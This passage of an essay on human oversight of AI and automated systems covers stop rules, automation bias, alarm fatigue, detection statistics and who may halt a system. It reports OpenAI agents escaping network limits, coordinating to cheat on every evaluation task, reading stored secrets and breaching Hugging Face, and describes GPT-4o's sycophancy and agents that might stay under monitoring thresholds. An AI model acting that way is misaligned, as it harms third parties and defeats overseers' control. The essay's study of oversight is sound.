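In addition to those 30 minutes, OpenAI allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring first detects concerning activity, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That hour doesn't include any time the activity went on before the monitoring detected it.

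Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes procedures that call for an immediate pause once the half hour is over. OpenAI's own wording, that teams "are expected to pause", seems to leave more room for judgement. A person must also carry out the rule, so the run continues if nobody answers the page or everyone thinks someone else is handling it.

A similar rule would suit the refund agent. At a 20% error rate, half an hour of errors costs $4,000, which is just enough time for six clerks to split and review a second sample of 50 decisions. An OpenAI responder has a harder job because no standard sample will show whether an agent's unfamiliar action was an attack or a harmless mistake. She will probably be uncertain more often when time runs out, so the default matters more at OpenAI than at the retailer.

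### The incident of 20 September 2026

About a month after OpenAI published the rule, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Most of the published times come from two press reports, The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

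| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes of the breach | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert |
| Three minutes later | A person began to review it |
| About two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | Staff stopped the run by hand |
| Afterwards | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 25 September | OpenAI published a report on the incident |
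| 1 October | Training resumed, 11 days after the incident |

The alert arrived in half the time that OpenAI allows, and a person looked at it almost at once. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were then confused about whether it should have been stopped. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI's rule required a pause within about 48 minutes of the breach. The agent kept running for well over two hours.

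The delay therefore came mostly after the alert. OpenAI had a default, but its staff seem to have been unsure whether a person or a machine was supposed to apply it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that since November, an order to stop a research job takes effect within 35 seconds, but a person or a machine still has to give the order.

OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the first assumption was false. Other runs may have depended on it too, so OpenAI paused much more than the run that had raised the alert, although the agent had done little visible harm. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and carried out further attack tests.

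Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If that is correct, the response times for the chatbot incident cover only one of that weekend's problems, and a company can't measure its response time for incidents it doesn't know about.

In October, OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the expanded monitoring. The Tribune reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay after it had studied the attack, so a new kind of attack might take longer to detect. The replay also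 tested only the alert, not the response, which was slow in September even though the alert worked.

### What people miss when they check a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's advice. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow a recommendation despite contrary evidence.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors among students doing a simulated flight task, some of whom had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, only 59% of the students using it responded, compared with 97% of those working without it. When the aid wrongly recommended an action, about 65% followed it, although correct instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

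Experts make mistakes similar to those of students in a simulator, who may not take much care. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
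| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Some of those mammograms may have been hard to read anyway, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gap.

Newer experiments have tested language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training on AI, to two groups. One group received correct advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The doctors knew that AI can be wrong and could reject the advice, but they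 still failed to catch many of the errors. The study was small, and doctors may be more careful or more rushed with real patients than with written cases.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to say whether a suggestion was wrong, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, probably because approving one was less work. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably.

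The retailer could easily make the same mistake. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to report an error, she has a reason to approve it. It would be better to let her mark the refund as wrong with one click and have someone else write the report.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The refund agent's normal error rate is also 1%. If a clerk missed 30% of the agent's errors, the hourly sample would still raise an alert for a 20% fault about 98% of the time, but she would underestimate losses in normal operation.

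#### Too many alarms

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many alarms, most of them false, that they respond slowly or stop responding. Hospitals have studied it for years because bedside monitors sound constantly. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

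That study counted alarms and did not measure how many real emergencies the nurses missed. But the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, said in 2013 that it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of which ended in death. Alarm fatigue was a common factor, along with faulty settings and alarms that staff couldn't hear.

People may also respond to alarms less often when the alarms are less reliable. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If clerks did the same with alerts that are right 7% of the time, they would ignore 13 out of 14. The experiment didn't test alarms this unreliable, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the retailer should not page anyone for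 only three errors.

The retailer could let software check the second sample and page a clerk only if both samples raise an alert. If the samples are independent, she would then receive a false page about once every seven months instead of every three days. Without the second check, a company with 30 such agents would face about ten false alarms a day. The clerk would also hear about fewer of the milder faults, however, so the retailer should review the four-hour figures separately.

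### Testers' unease and the GPT-4o update

Reviewers sometimes notice a problem that no measurement has detected, and a company has to decide in advance how much weight to give their concerns. OpenAI faced this question in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published that May. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts), and the testers had not named it as the problem. The company weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

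OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. The company later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

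The decision to release the update was poor even without hindsight, because the favourable results were weak evidence about sycophancy. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model could do well in a trial that measured whether users liked it. The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar feelings about updates that caused no trouble, and cancelling every release that someone disliked would block most releases.

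Suppose one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the good ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 24%. If users like faulty updates as often as good ones, a favourable user trial leaves that chance at 24%, however many people take part. A favourable trial can outweigh the testers' unease only if faulty updates are less likely to get one.

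With these numbers, three out of four updates that worried the testers would still be fine. Their worry is therefore a poor reason to cancel an update, but a good reason to delay it for a few days while someone finds out what is bothering them. The testers could have shown examples of the replies they disliked, and other staff could have built a test from those examples. If OpenAI had released the update anyway, it would at least have known what to watch for.

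OpenAI went further and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to block one because of qualitative signals even when user trials look good. Such a promise is most useful if the company also states whose concern is enough to delay a release and who may overrule that concern.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence. If the clerk needs three minutes to check each flagged refund, ten an hour leave half her time for other work. If the simple program starts flagging more refunds and 30 an hour reach her, she will have only two minutes for each, and she will either approve some without reading them or fall behind. The retailer should limit her queue and bring in a second clerk when it is full.

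She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the screen shows the agent's verdict first, she may look for reasons to agree with it. She should see the claim, the receipt and the policy, make her own decision, and only then see the agent's. For an alert, she needs the error count, the decisions behind it and any recent changes to the system. She also needs to see whether the agent is still running, and whether the system will stop it automatically or is waiting for her. OpenAI's staff apparently had no clear answer to that last question in September.

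Competence means knowing both the work and the software. A clerk who has handled returns for years will recognise a strange receipt sooner than an engineer, though the engineer is more likely to know why the agent accepted it. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it mentions automation bias. The experiments with radiologists and doctors suggest that training alone won't be enough.

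Finally, the retailer must not penalise a reviewer for a reasonable false alarm. If she pauses the agent whenever two samples raise an alert, about one pause in six will be needless even if she makes no mistakes. Colleagues will notice each needless pause within minutes, while a fault that she lets through may go unnoticed for weeks. If her manager counts only the needless pauses, she will learn to delay pausing the agent.

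The manager can judge her more fairly by occasionally adding known bad refunds to her queue and recording how many she finds. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This also makes bad refunds less rare in her queue, which should help her notice the real ones. Staff should rehearse the whole response, from the page at two in the morning to pausing the agent, because a reviewer who is good at spotting bad refunds may still not know who is supposed to switch off the agent.

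## Deciding when to stop

When two consecutive samples of refunds raise an alert, the person on duty can be about 84% confident that the agent is faulty. Whether she should pause the agent at that point depends on how much a needless pause would cost and how much a real fault would cost while the agent kept running. The retailer can work out both costs before anything goes wrong.

### The break-even probability

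Stopping the system is worthwhile when p × H > C, where p is the probability that the fault is real, H is the harm the stop would avert, and C is the loss caused by stopping. Dividing both sides by H gives the break-even probability, C/H, above which stopping is the better choice.

If the refund agent stops, 25 clerks have to take over its work. If emergency cover costs $80 per clerk per hour, the cost of stopping, C, is $2,000 an hour. A fault that raises the error rate from 1% to 20% adds 95 bad payments an hour, so the loss from letting the agent run, H, is $7,600 an hour. The break-even probability of a fault is 2,000/7,600, or about 26%.

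A single alert is right about 7% of the time. Stopping the agent for an hour after one alert would cost $2,000 and avert an expected loss of about $500. After two alerts, the expected loss is about $6,400, so the person on duty should have the first alert reviewed and pause the agent after the second. The agent keeps running during the review, in which six clerks take half an hour to check another sample. At 7%, the expected extra loss from that half hour is about $260, while stopping the agent for the same time would cost $1,000.

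The length of the review doesn't change the break-even probability if the harm and the cost both build up steadily, since a two-hour review doubles both, but it does if the harm speeds up. Suppose customers are telling one another about wording that fools the agent, and the extra loss doubles each hour, from $7,600 in the first hour to $15,200 in the second. Leaving the agent running during a two-hour review then risks $22,800, while stopping it costs $4,000, so the break-even probability falls to 17.5%. For a three-hour review it is 11%. The doubling can't continue much longer, because the agent handles only $40,000 of claims an hour, but many systems have no such limit.

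H should include only harm that a stop can still prevent. If the agent has already lost $56,000 overnight, that loss is a reason to investigate, but it should not affect the decision to let the agent run for another hour. H should also include losses to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and C should include the inconvenience to customers if the clerks fall behind.

Comparing the cost of a stop with the expected damage gives little guidance when the possible harm is enormous. If a stop costs $1 million and could avert $10 billion of damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage is above one in 10,000. Nobody can tell whether an unfamiliar alert has a one in 10,000 or a one in 100,000 chance of being serious, so the calculation would justify stopping for almost anything odd. For harms of that size, an observable event is a better trigger, such as an agent reaching a network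 it should not be able to reach.

### Quickest detection

Waiting for a second alert reduces false alarms but adds some delay. Statisticians study this trade-off as the problem of quickest detection. Observations arrive one after another, and at some unknown moment the process behind them changes. The aim is to detect the change as soon as possible without raising false alarms too often.

The retailer's hourly check of 50 decisions raises an alert at three errors. Requiring four errors would cut false alarms from one every three days to one every 26 days. But a mild fault with a 3% error rate would then go unnoticed for 16 hours on average, up from about five.

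The retailer can get a better trade-off by using the same 50 checks differently. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running score instead of starting over with each sample. When a fault makes 20% of refunds wrong, a wrong refund is 20 times as likely as in normal operation, and a correct one is about 0.81 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, one wrong refund is as much evidence for the fault as 14 correct ones are against it. So the checker adds 14 points for each wrong refund and subtracts one for each correct refund, but never lets the score fall below zero. She raises an alert when the score reaches a set limit.

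| Score that raises an alert | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a 20% fault |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9 days | 19 minutes |
| 43 | 4.5 months | 27 minutes |

These figures assume that staff check one decision every 72 seconds, as the agent makes them. With the higher limit, false alarms become about 16 times rarer and detection takes only eight minutes longer. In problems like this, each extra minute of watching typically reduces false alarms by a roughly constant factor, so the benefit of a short wait often far outweighs the harm from the delay. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

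His proof assumes the statistician knows what both normal and faulty behaviour look like. The score is tuned to a 20% fault, and with the lower limit it takes more than ten hours on average to detect a 3% fault. When an AI agent does something nobody has seen before, there are no known error rates to compare, so the people watching have to decide with much poorer information.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

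Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old program, unused since 2003, that would keep sending orders after it had bought or sold the shares the customer wanted. The times below come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

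| Stage | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began sending automated emails about an error; staff received 97 before the market opened |
| Recognition | 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and senior staff saw a large position building up in one account |
| Decision | After 9:30 a.m. | Technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading |
| Stop | About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped sending the orders |

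In 45 minutes the system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The break-even rule would have favoured disconnecting the system almost immediately. Suppose a halt would have cost Knight $20 million in lost business and penalties. Ten more minutes of the fault cost about $100 million, so Knight needed to be only 20% sure that something was wrong. Its senior staff could already see unintended trades worth billions of dollars building up.

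Knight's staff had no rule for which warning signs should lead them to stop the system. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits, so staff had to memorize them. Knight also had no procedures to guide staff in an incident, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because it already had one for some of one trading group's strategies.

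The technicians then made the fault worse. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, so those servers began running the old program too. Stopping a system, unlike repairing it, doesn't depend on the right diagnosis, so people who don't yet understand a fault should usually stop the system before trying to fix it.

The 97 emails are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read such messages. Still, acting on them would have caused very little disruption, since normal trading did not start for another 89 minutes. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

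### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Knight had 45 minutes to decide, while OpenAI had several weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using internet access they were not supposed to have |
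| First decision | 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a cybersecurity evaluation; they advised that it did not need to stop |
| Brief stop | 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and took it offline |
| Restart | 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| Harm | 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Second alert | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Monitoring flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI |
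| Stop | 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff began stopping the evaluation runs |
| Recognition | 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier |

OpenAI recognised the connection only after it had begun to stop the runs, about eight weeks after the first sign. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, written before the technical report came out, put the gap at a week or more. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

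The decision on 27 June matters most because it came two weeks before the break-in. The staff on call traced the alert to the right evaluation and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They were nearly certain that something unexpected was happening, so their estimate of p in the rule was about right, but they seem to have set H much too low by underestimating how much harm could follow.

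Suppose that ending the run would have wasted $100,000 of computing and staff time, and that a break-in at another company does $10 million of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. Even with that low threshold, letting the run continue was not an obvious mistake, because OpenAI's staff could not know which odd event would lead to a break-in. An OpenAI employee quoted by The Decoder said that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. If only one such event in 200 led to a break-in, stopping for all of them would cost twice as much as the damage it prevented. The case for stopping therefore depends on this alert having been worse than most. I think it was, since the agents were already working together and moving through the network. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted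 sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The agents also worked much faster than the people responsible for them. Metz and Stone write that the agents carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board and took only four hours to develop a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. The report covers events up to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the times of its later response.

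On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. Less than three hours after the alert, agents began reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. They later took administrator control of a group of its servers. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule had already existed and the alert had received the highest priority, staff would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, about two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

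The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, responded faster that month, ending runs of its own within an hour of detecting a problem. An hour is a good response time for a test, where a needless stop usually means little more than running it again. But that hour doesn't include any time before the problem was noticed. OpenAI's eight weeks also began at detection, when a team noticed the agents' internet access in late May, so the delay had more to do with how people responded than with slow detection.

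In OpenAI's replay of the incident, its new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that nobody has published an independent check of this replay. Thirty hours would be ample time to stop the system, but OpenAI's staff had two weeks after the 27 June alert, so an earlier alert would have helped only if they had also taken it more seriously.

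### Should people stop a system by default?

A company could skip the calculation and stop a system whenever nobody can rule out a serious fault. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works this way for the most severe alerts. The policy has three premises:

1. Delay multiplies harm.
2. A stop can be undone, while the harm often can't.
3. False stops are cheap.

All three held for OpenAI in June. The agents were gaining access day by day, Hugging Face could not take back what the agents had seen, and no customer was waiting for the evaluation's result. All three also hold fairly well for most training runs and tests, although larger runs cost more to stop. They are less reliable once people depend on a system.

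#### When delay does not multiply harm

Some faults do the same small amount of damage every hour. If a new version of the refund agent writes clumsy emails, each day does no more harm than the last, and staff can correct the instructions while the agent keeps working. Other faults do all their damage at once. If the agent has sent a file of account numbers to a stranger, pausing it won't retrieve the file. A pause would still make sense if the agent might send a second file, and the company should judge that risk by looking at the cause of the leak.

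A stop can also leave a dangerous job half done. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Its losses came from those positions. Stopping was still right, because each extra minute would have made them larger.

#### When a stop cannot be undone

Pausing an AI system can permanently harm the people who rely on it, even if the operator later switches it back on. A bank that halts an AI system for screening payments has to hold the payments or send them unscreened. If it holds them, some wages arrive late and some house purchases fall through. If it sends them, criminals may take money that the bank never recovers.

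Cutting the power to a self-driving car on a motorway may be more dangerous than letting it drive on with a faulty sensor until it reaches the hard shoulder. Engineers of moving machines therefore have to design a safe state for the machine to reach, rather than rely on switching it off.

#### When false stops are expensive

Suppose a hospital uses AI to move urgent brain scans to the front of the queue. Radiologists eventually read every scan, but an urgent one waits five minutes with the AI system and 40 minutes without it. If four urgent scans arrive each hour, stopping the system would add a total of 140 minutes of waiting for each hour's patients.

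Now suppose a fault makes the system miss half of the urgent scans, which then wait 40 minutes like the rest. The fault adds 70 minutes of waiting, half as much as a stop would, so the hospital should keep using the system even if it is certain about the fault, and have a doctor look quickly through the scans the system did not flag.

The answer changes if the fault sends missed scans to the back of the queue, where they wait two hours. The two missed patients then wait an extra 230 minutes in total, and stopping is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 140/230, or 61%, more than twice the refund agent's break-even point. Below that probability, a policy of stopping when in doubt would do more harm than good, even though the possible harm is much more serious than a few bad refunds.

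False stops also do more harm when several organisations stop together. If ten hospitals in a region use the same model and all halt it on the same warning, they will all need extra radiologists on the same afternoon. And if outsiders can cause a stop, somebody may do it on purpose. A person with a grudge against the retailer could send in enough fake claims to trigger two alerts and close the automated refund desk, costing the company $2,000 an hour.

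#### Lowering the cost of a stop

These objections show that a company has to choose the default separately for each system, based on the cost of its fallback, rather than always defaulting to continuing. It can also lower that cost. If the retailer kept a simple program that could approve small, routine claims, it might need only ten clerks during a stop instead of 25. A stop would then cost $800 an hour, and the break-even probability would drop from 26% to about 11%. A hospital that trained nurses to spot the most urgent scans could likewise justify stopping sooner.

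Stopping by default works best against delay in deciding whether to stop. Knight's technicians were trying to help, and each minute they spent looking for the cause probably seemed reasonable. A default would have set a point at which they had to pause the search and stop the system.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Stock exchanges have used fixed rules to trigger trading halts, called circuit breakers, since the crash of October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Under the current US rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The first two levels don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

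The exchanges don't have to decide whether a fall is justified. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted trading on four days. Investors had good reasons to sell, so in a sense all four were false alarms, but each halt lasted only 15 minutes. The rule is easy to apply because everyone can see the index and nobody disputes its value. No official has to defend the decision to stop or worry about being blamed for a needless halt.

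In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, the second time within half an hour of the opening. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors who saw a 5% fall had a strong reason to sell before a 7% fall locked them in, and their selling probably helped to cause that further fall. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

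Anyone who knows a threshold can stay below it. A fraudster who learns that the refund agent stops at $4,000 of losses in an hour can take $3,000 an hour instead. An AI agent that can read its own monitoring rules might also learn to stay just under the limits, even if no one intended it to. The retailer should keep its exact figures private and also use a limit over a longer period, such as its daily one, to catch thefts that stay under the hourly limit.

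A fixed rule also misses whatever it doesn't measure. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the overall market barely changed, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not stop them. Someone with the authority to disconnect Knight's system could have acted on what they saw on the screen. Judgement is most useful for events like this, which nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

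People are worse at stopping on time. They want to understand a problem first, they don't want to waste colleagues' work, and a fault that has gone on for 20 minutes without disaster starts to look tolerable. The rule can sensibly set the latest time for a stop, while people can stop sooner if they are worried. They should not be able to postpone the stop just because they want more time. In a hospital, where stopping can lead to deaths, a doctor may need the power to override the rule, but she should have to give her reasons at the time.

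For the refund agent, a fixed rule can cost less than waiting for a person to decide. Suppose software pauses the agent automatically whenever two samples in a row raise an alert. With no fault present, that happens about once every seven months, so false stops of an hour each would cost about $3,300 a year. A person who has to wake up, log in and think might take ten minutes longer than the software to pause a faulty agent. With a 20% fault about every six weeks, that delay would cost about $11,000 a year. The retailer should let the software stop the agent and leave the person to decide cases the rule does not cover, such as a single alert with five errors on the day after an update.

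## Who has the authority to stop a system

Software can pause the refund agent after two alerts in a row, but a person has to handle every case the rule doesn't cover and decide when the agent goes back to work. Companies tend to ask who holds the kill switch, as if there were only one power to assign. There are four:

- **Calling for a stop** means telling someone who can order a stop that the system should be stopped.
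- **Ordering a stop** means halting the system without first getting permission, which is what stop authority allows.
- **Overruling** means cancelling another person's stop or rejecting a call for one.
- **Restarting** means putting the system back to work.

If a retailer names who can order its AI agent to be stopped but not who can approve a restart, a sales director worried about queues could have the agent running again ten minutes later.

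### Dividing the powers

The retailer might divide them like this:

| | Call for a stop | Order a stop | Overrule a stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk on duty** | Yes | A pause, at red level or after two alerts | No | No |
| **System's owner (head of payments)** | Yes | A pause, at any time | Only a pause below red level that her own staff ordered | After a stop below red level |
| **Risk and security staff** | Yes | A pause, at any time | No | Must agree to any restart after a red-level stop |
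| **Executives** | Yes | A pause or a shutdown | Yes, with written reasons | After a red-level stop |
| **Board** | Yes | A pause or a shutdown | Yes | Only if executives and risk staff disagree |

Junior staff can order a pause, but only senior staff can cancel a serious one. Losses grow while staff wait for someone senior to decide whether to stop, which is how many companies would instinctively handle a severe problem. A fault that raises the error rate to 20% costs an extra $7,600 an hour, so waiting ten minutes for the head of payments to answer her phone costs about $1,300, an hour for an executive costs $7,600, and two days for a board meeting costs almost $365,000. By comparison, the retailer loses $2,000 if the clerk pauses the agent unnecessarily for an hour.

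The right level depends on how severe the harm is and how fast it grows.

| | Harm grows slowly | Harm grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | The owner decides during working hours | The person on duty pauses the system and tells the owner |
| **Severe harm** | Executives decide within a day, with advice from risk staff | Software or the person on duty stops the system at once, and executives decide whether it may run again |

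The agent might gradually begin to refuse more valid claims from customers who write poor English. That is serious, but a clerk would struggle to see the pattern in one night, and executives have time to look at the evidence. They don't have that time when harm is severe and fast, so in those cases they should decide whether to resume the system after it has been stopped.

The power to restart can also be held at too senior a level. Replacing the agent with clerks costs $48,000 a day. If every restart needed a board meeting two days away, each stop would cost $96,000, and staff would soon be reluctant to order one.

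### Letting anyone stop the work

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord when they see a defect. This lights a sign and calls a team leader, while the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If the leader solves the problem before then, she cancels the stop. Otherwise the line stops, so the worker's request takes effect even if nobody responds.

Workers pull the cord often where managers welcome it. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled it about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. BBC News attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Two plants are a small sample, and a pull doesn't always stop the line, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the number of defects alone.

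The oil and gas industry gives workers a stronger right, known as stop-work authority, which US offshore rules have required since 2013. Anyone on a rig may stop a task that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides that the danger is over.

A formal right to stop work does not guarantee that people will use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority when it exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the national commission that investigated the disaster. The crew also misread a pressure test that should have warned them, so they did not recognise the danger in time to stop work.

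Sometimes people don't act even when the danger is obvious and nobody would blame them for acting. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston early one morning in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Everyone there had the authority to press the marked stop button, but nobody had been given the job, and other passengers walked past it for more than 20 minutes. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

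Giving everyone the power to order a stop also increases false stops. If the retailer had 300 employees and each needlessly paused the agent once in five years, it would have 60 false stops a year, which would cost $120,000 if each lasted an hour. An outsider who pretended to be an employee could stop the agent too. Perez therefore argues that a system should check the identity and authority of whoever issues a stop command, using a mechanism that the AI agent can't reach.

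Toyota's arrangement would suit the retailer better. Any employee could press a button to start the half-hour review of a second sample, and the agent would pause after the half hour unless the clerks had cleared it. Most needless calls would then take up half an hour of the clerks' time, and an employee wouldn't need to be sure before pressing the button.

### Giving the job to a duty officer

A named duty officer can't assume that somebody else will act. The most common failure is that the officer is absent. The agent runs 168 hours a week, and someone who works 40 hours covers less than a quarter of that, so the retailer needs at least five trained people to have one on duty at all times.

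Even an officer on duty may miss a page. If she answers 90% of pages within ten minutes, one in ten goes unanswered for too long. If software then pages a deputy who is just as reliable, and the two miss pages independently, both will miss only one page in 100. But both will miss the page if the paging system breaks, which is a reason to let the software pause the agent when nobody answers.

An officer who is present and has the authority to stop a system may still ask permission first. When an explosion set fire to the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the connected Claymore platform kept sending oil into their shared pipeline, which fed the fire. Claymore's manager was reluctant to shut down production and spent time consulting the company's staff on shore. The disaster killed 167 people. A manager who rarely uses a power, and expects to have to justify the cost of using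 it, will probably want someone else to share the decision.

A written rule for when she must stop the agent, such as the retailer's red level, should reduce that reluctance. Rehearsals and a promise not to penalise pauses that turn out to be unnecessary should also reduce it.

### Using a committee

Committees are slow, mainly because people have to be found. Suppose a committee has five members, and each has an 80% chance of being reachable within half an hour. Whether the committee can stop the system in that time depends on how many members have to agree. If all those reached want to stop, the chances are:

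| Rule | Chance of a stop within half an hour |
|---|---|
| Any one member may order a stop | 99.97% |
| Three of the five must agree | 94% |
| All five must agree | 33% |

These figures leave out the time members spend talking. They also assume that one member being unreachable doesn't make the others more likely to be, which is too optimistic early on a Sunday morning. Still, the same five people can be the fastest or the slowest group to stop a system, depending on the rule they follow.

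A committee is better at decisions that can wait. Before a release or a restart, engineers, lawyers and customer staff may each know something the others don't, and a group is harder for one impatient executive to pressure. The retailer could let any member of its risk committee pause the agent, and require three members to agree before the agent restarts after a red-level stop.

### When stopping costs the decision-maker money

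The head of payments knows the refund agent best, but her pay may depend on how much money it saves. Suppose her bonus falls by 5% of what she spends on emergency clerks, which comes out of her budget, but by only 1% of the money lost to bad refunds, most of which appears in another department's accounts. Pausing the agent for an hour would cost her $100, while leaving it running for an hour with a 20% fault would cost her $76. So she would lose money by pausing the agent even if she were certain it was faulty, although the company should pause it if the probability of a fault is above 26%.

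Most alerts are ambiguous, so even an honest person with the authority to stop a system can easily find reasons to wait for more evidence when waiting is better for her personally.

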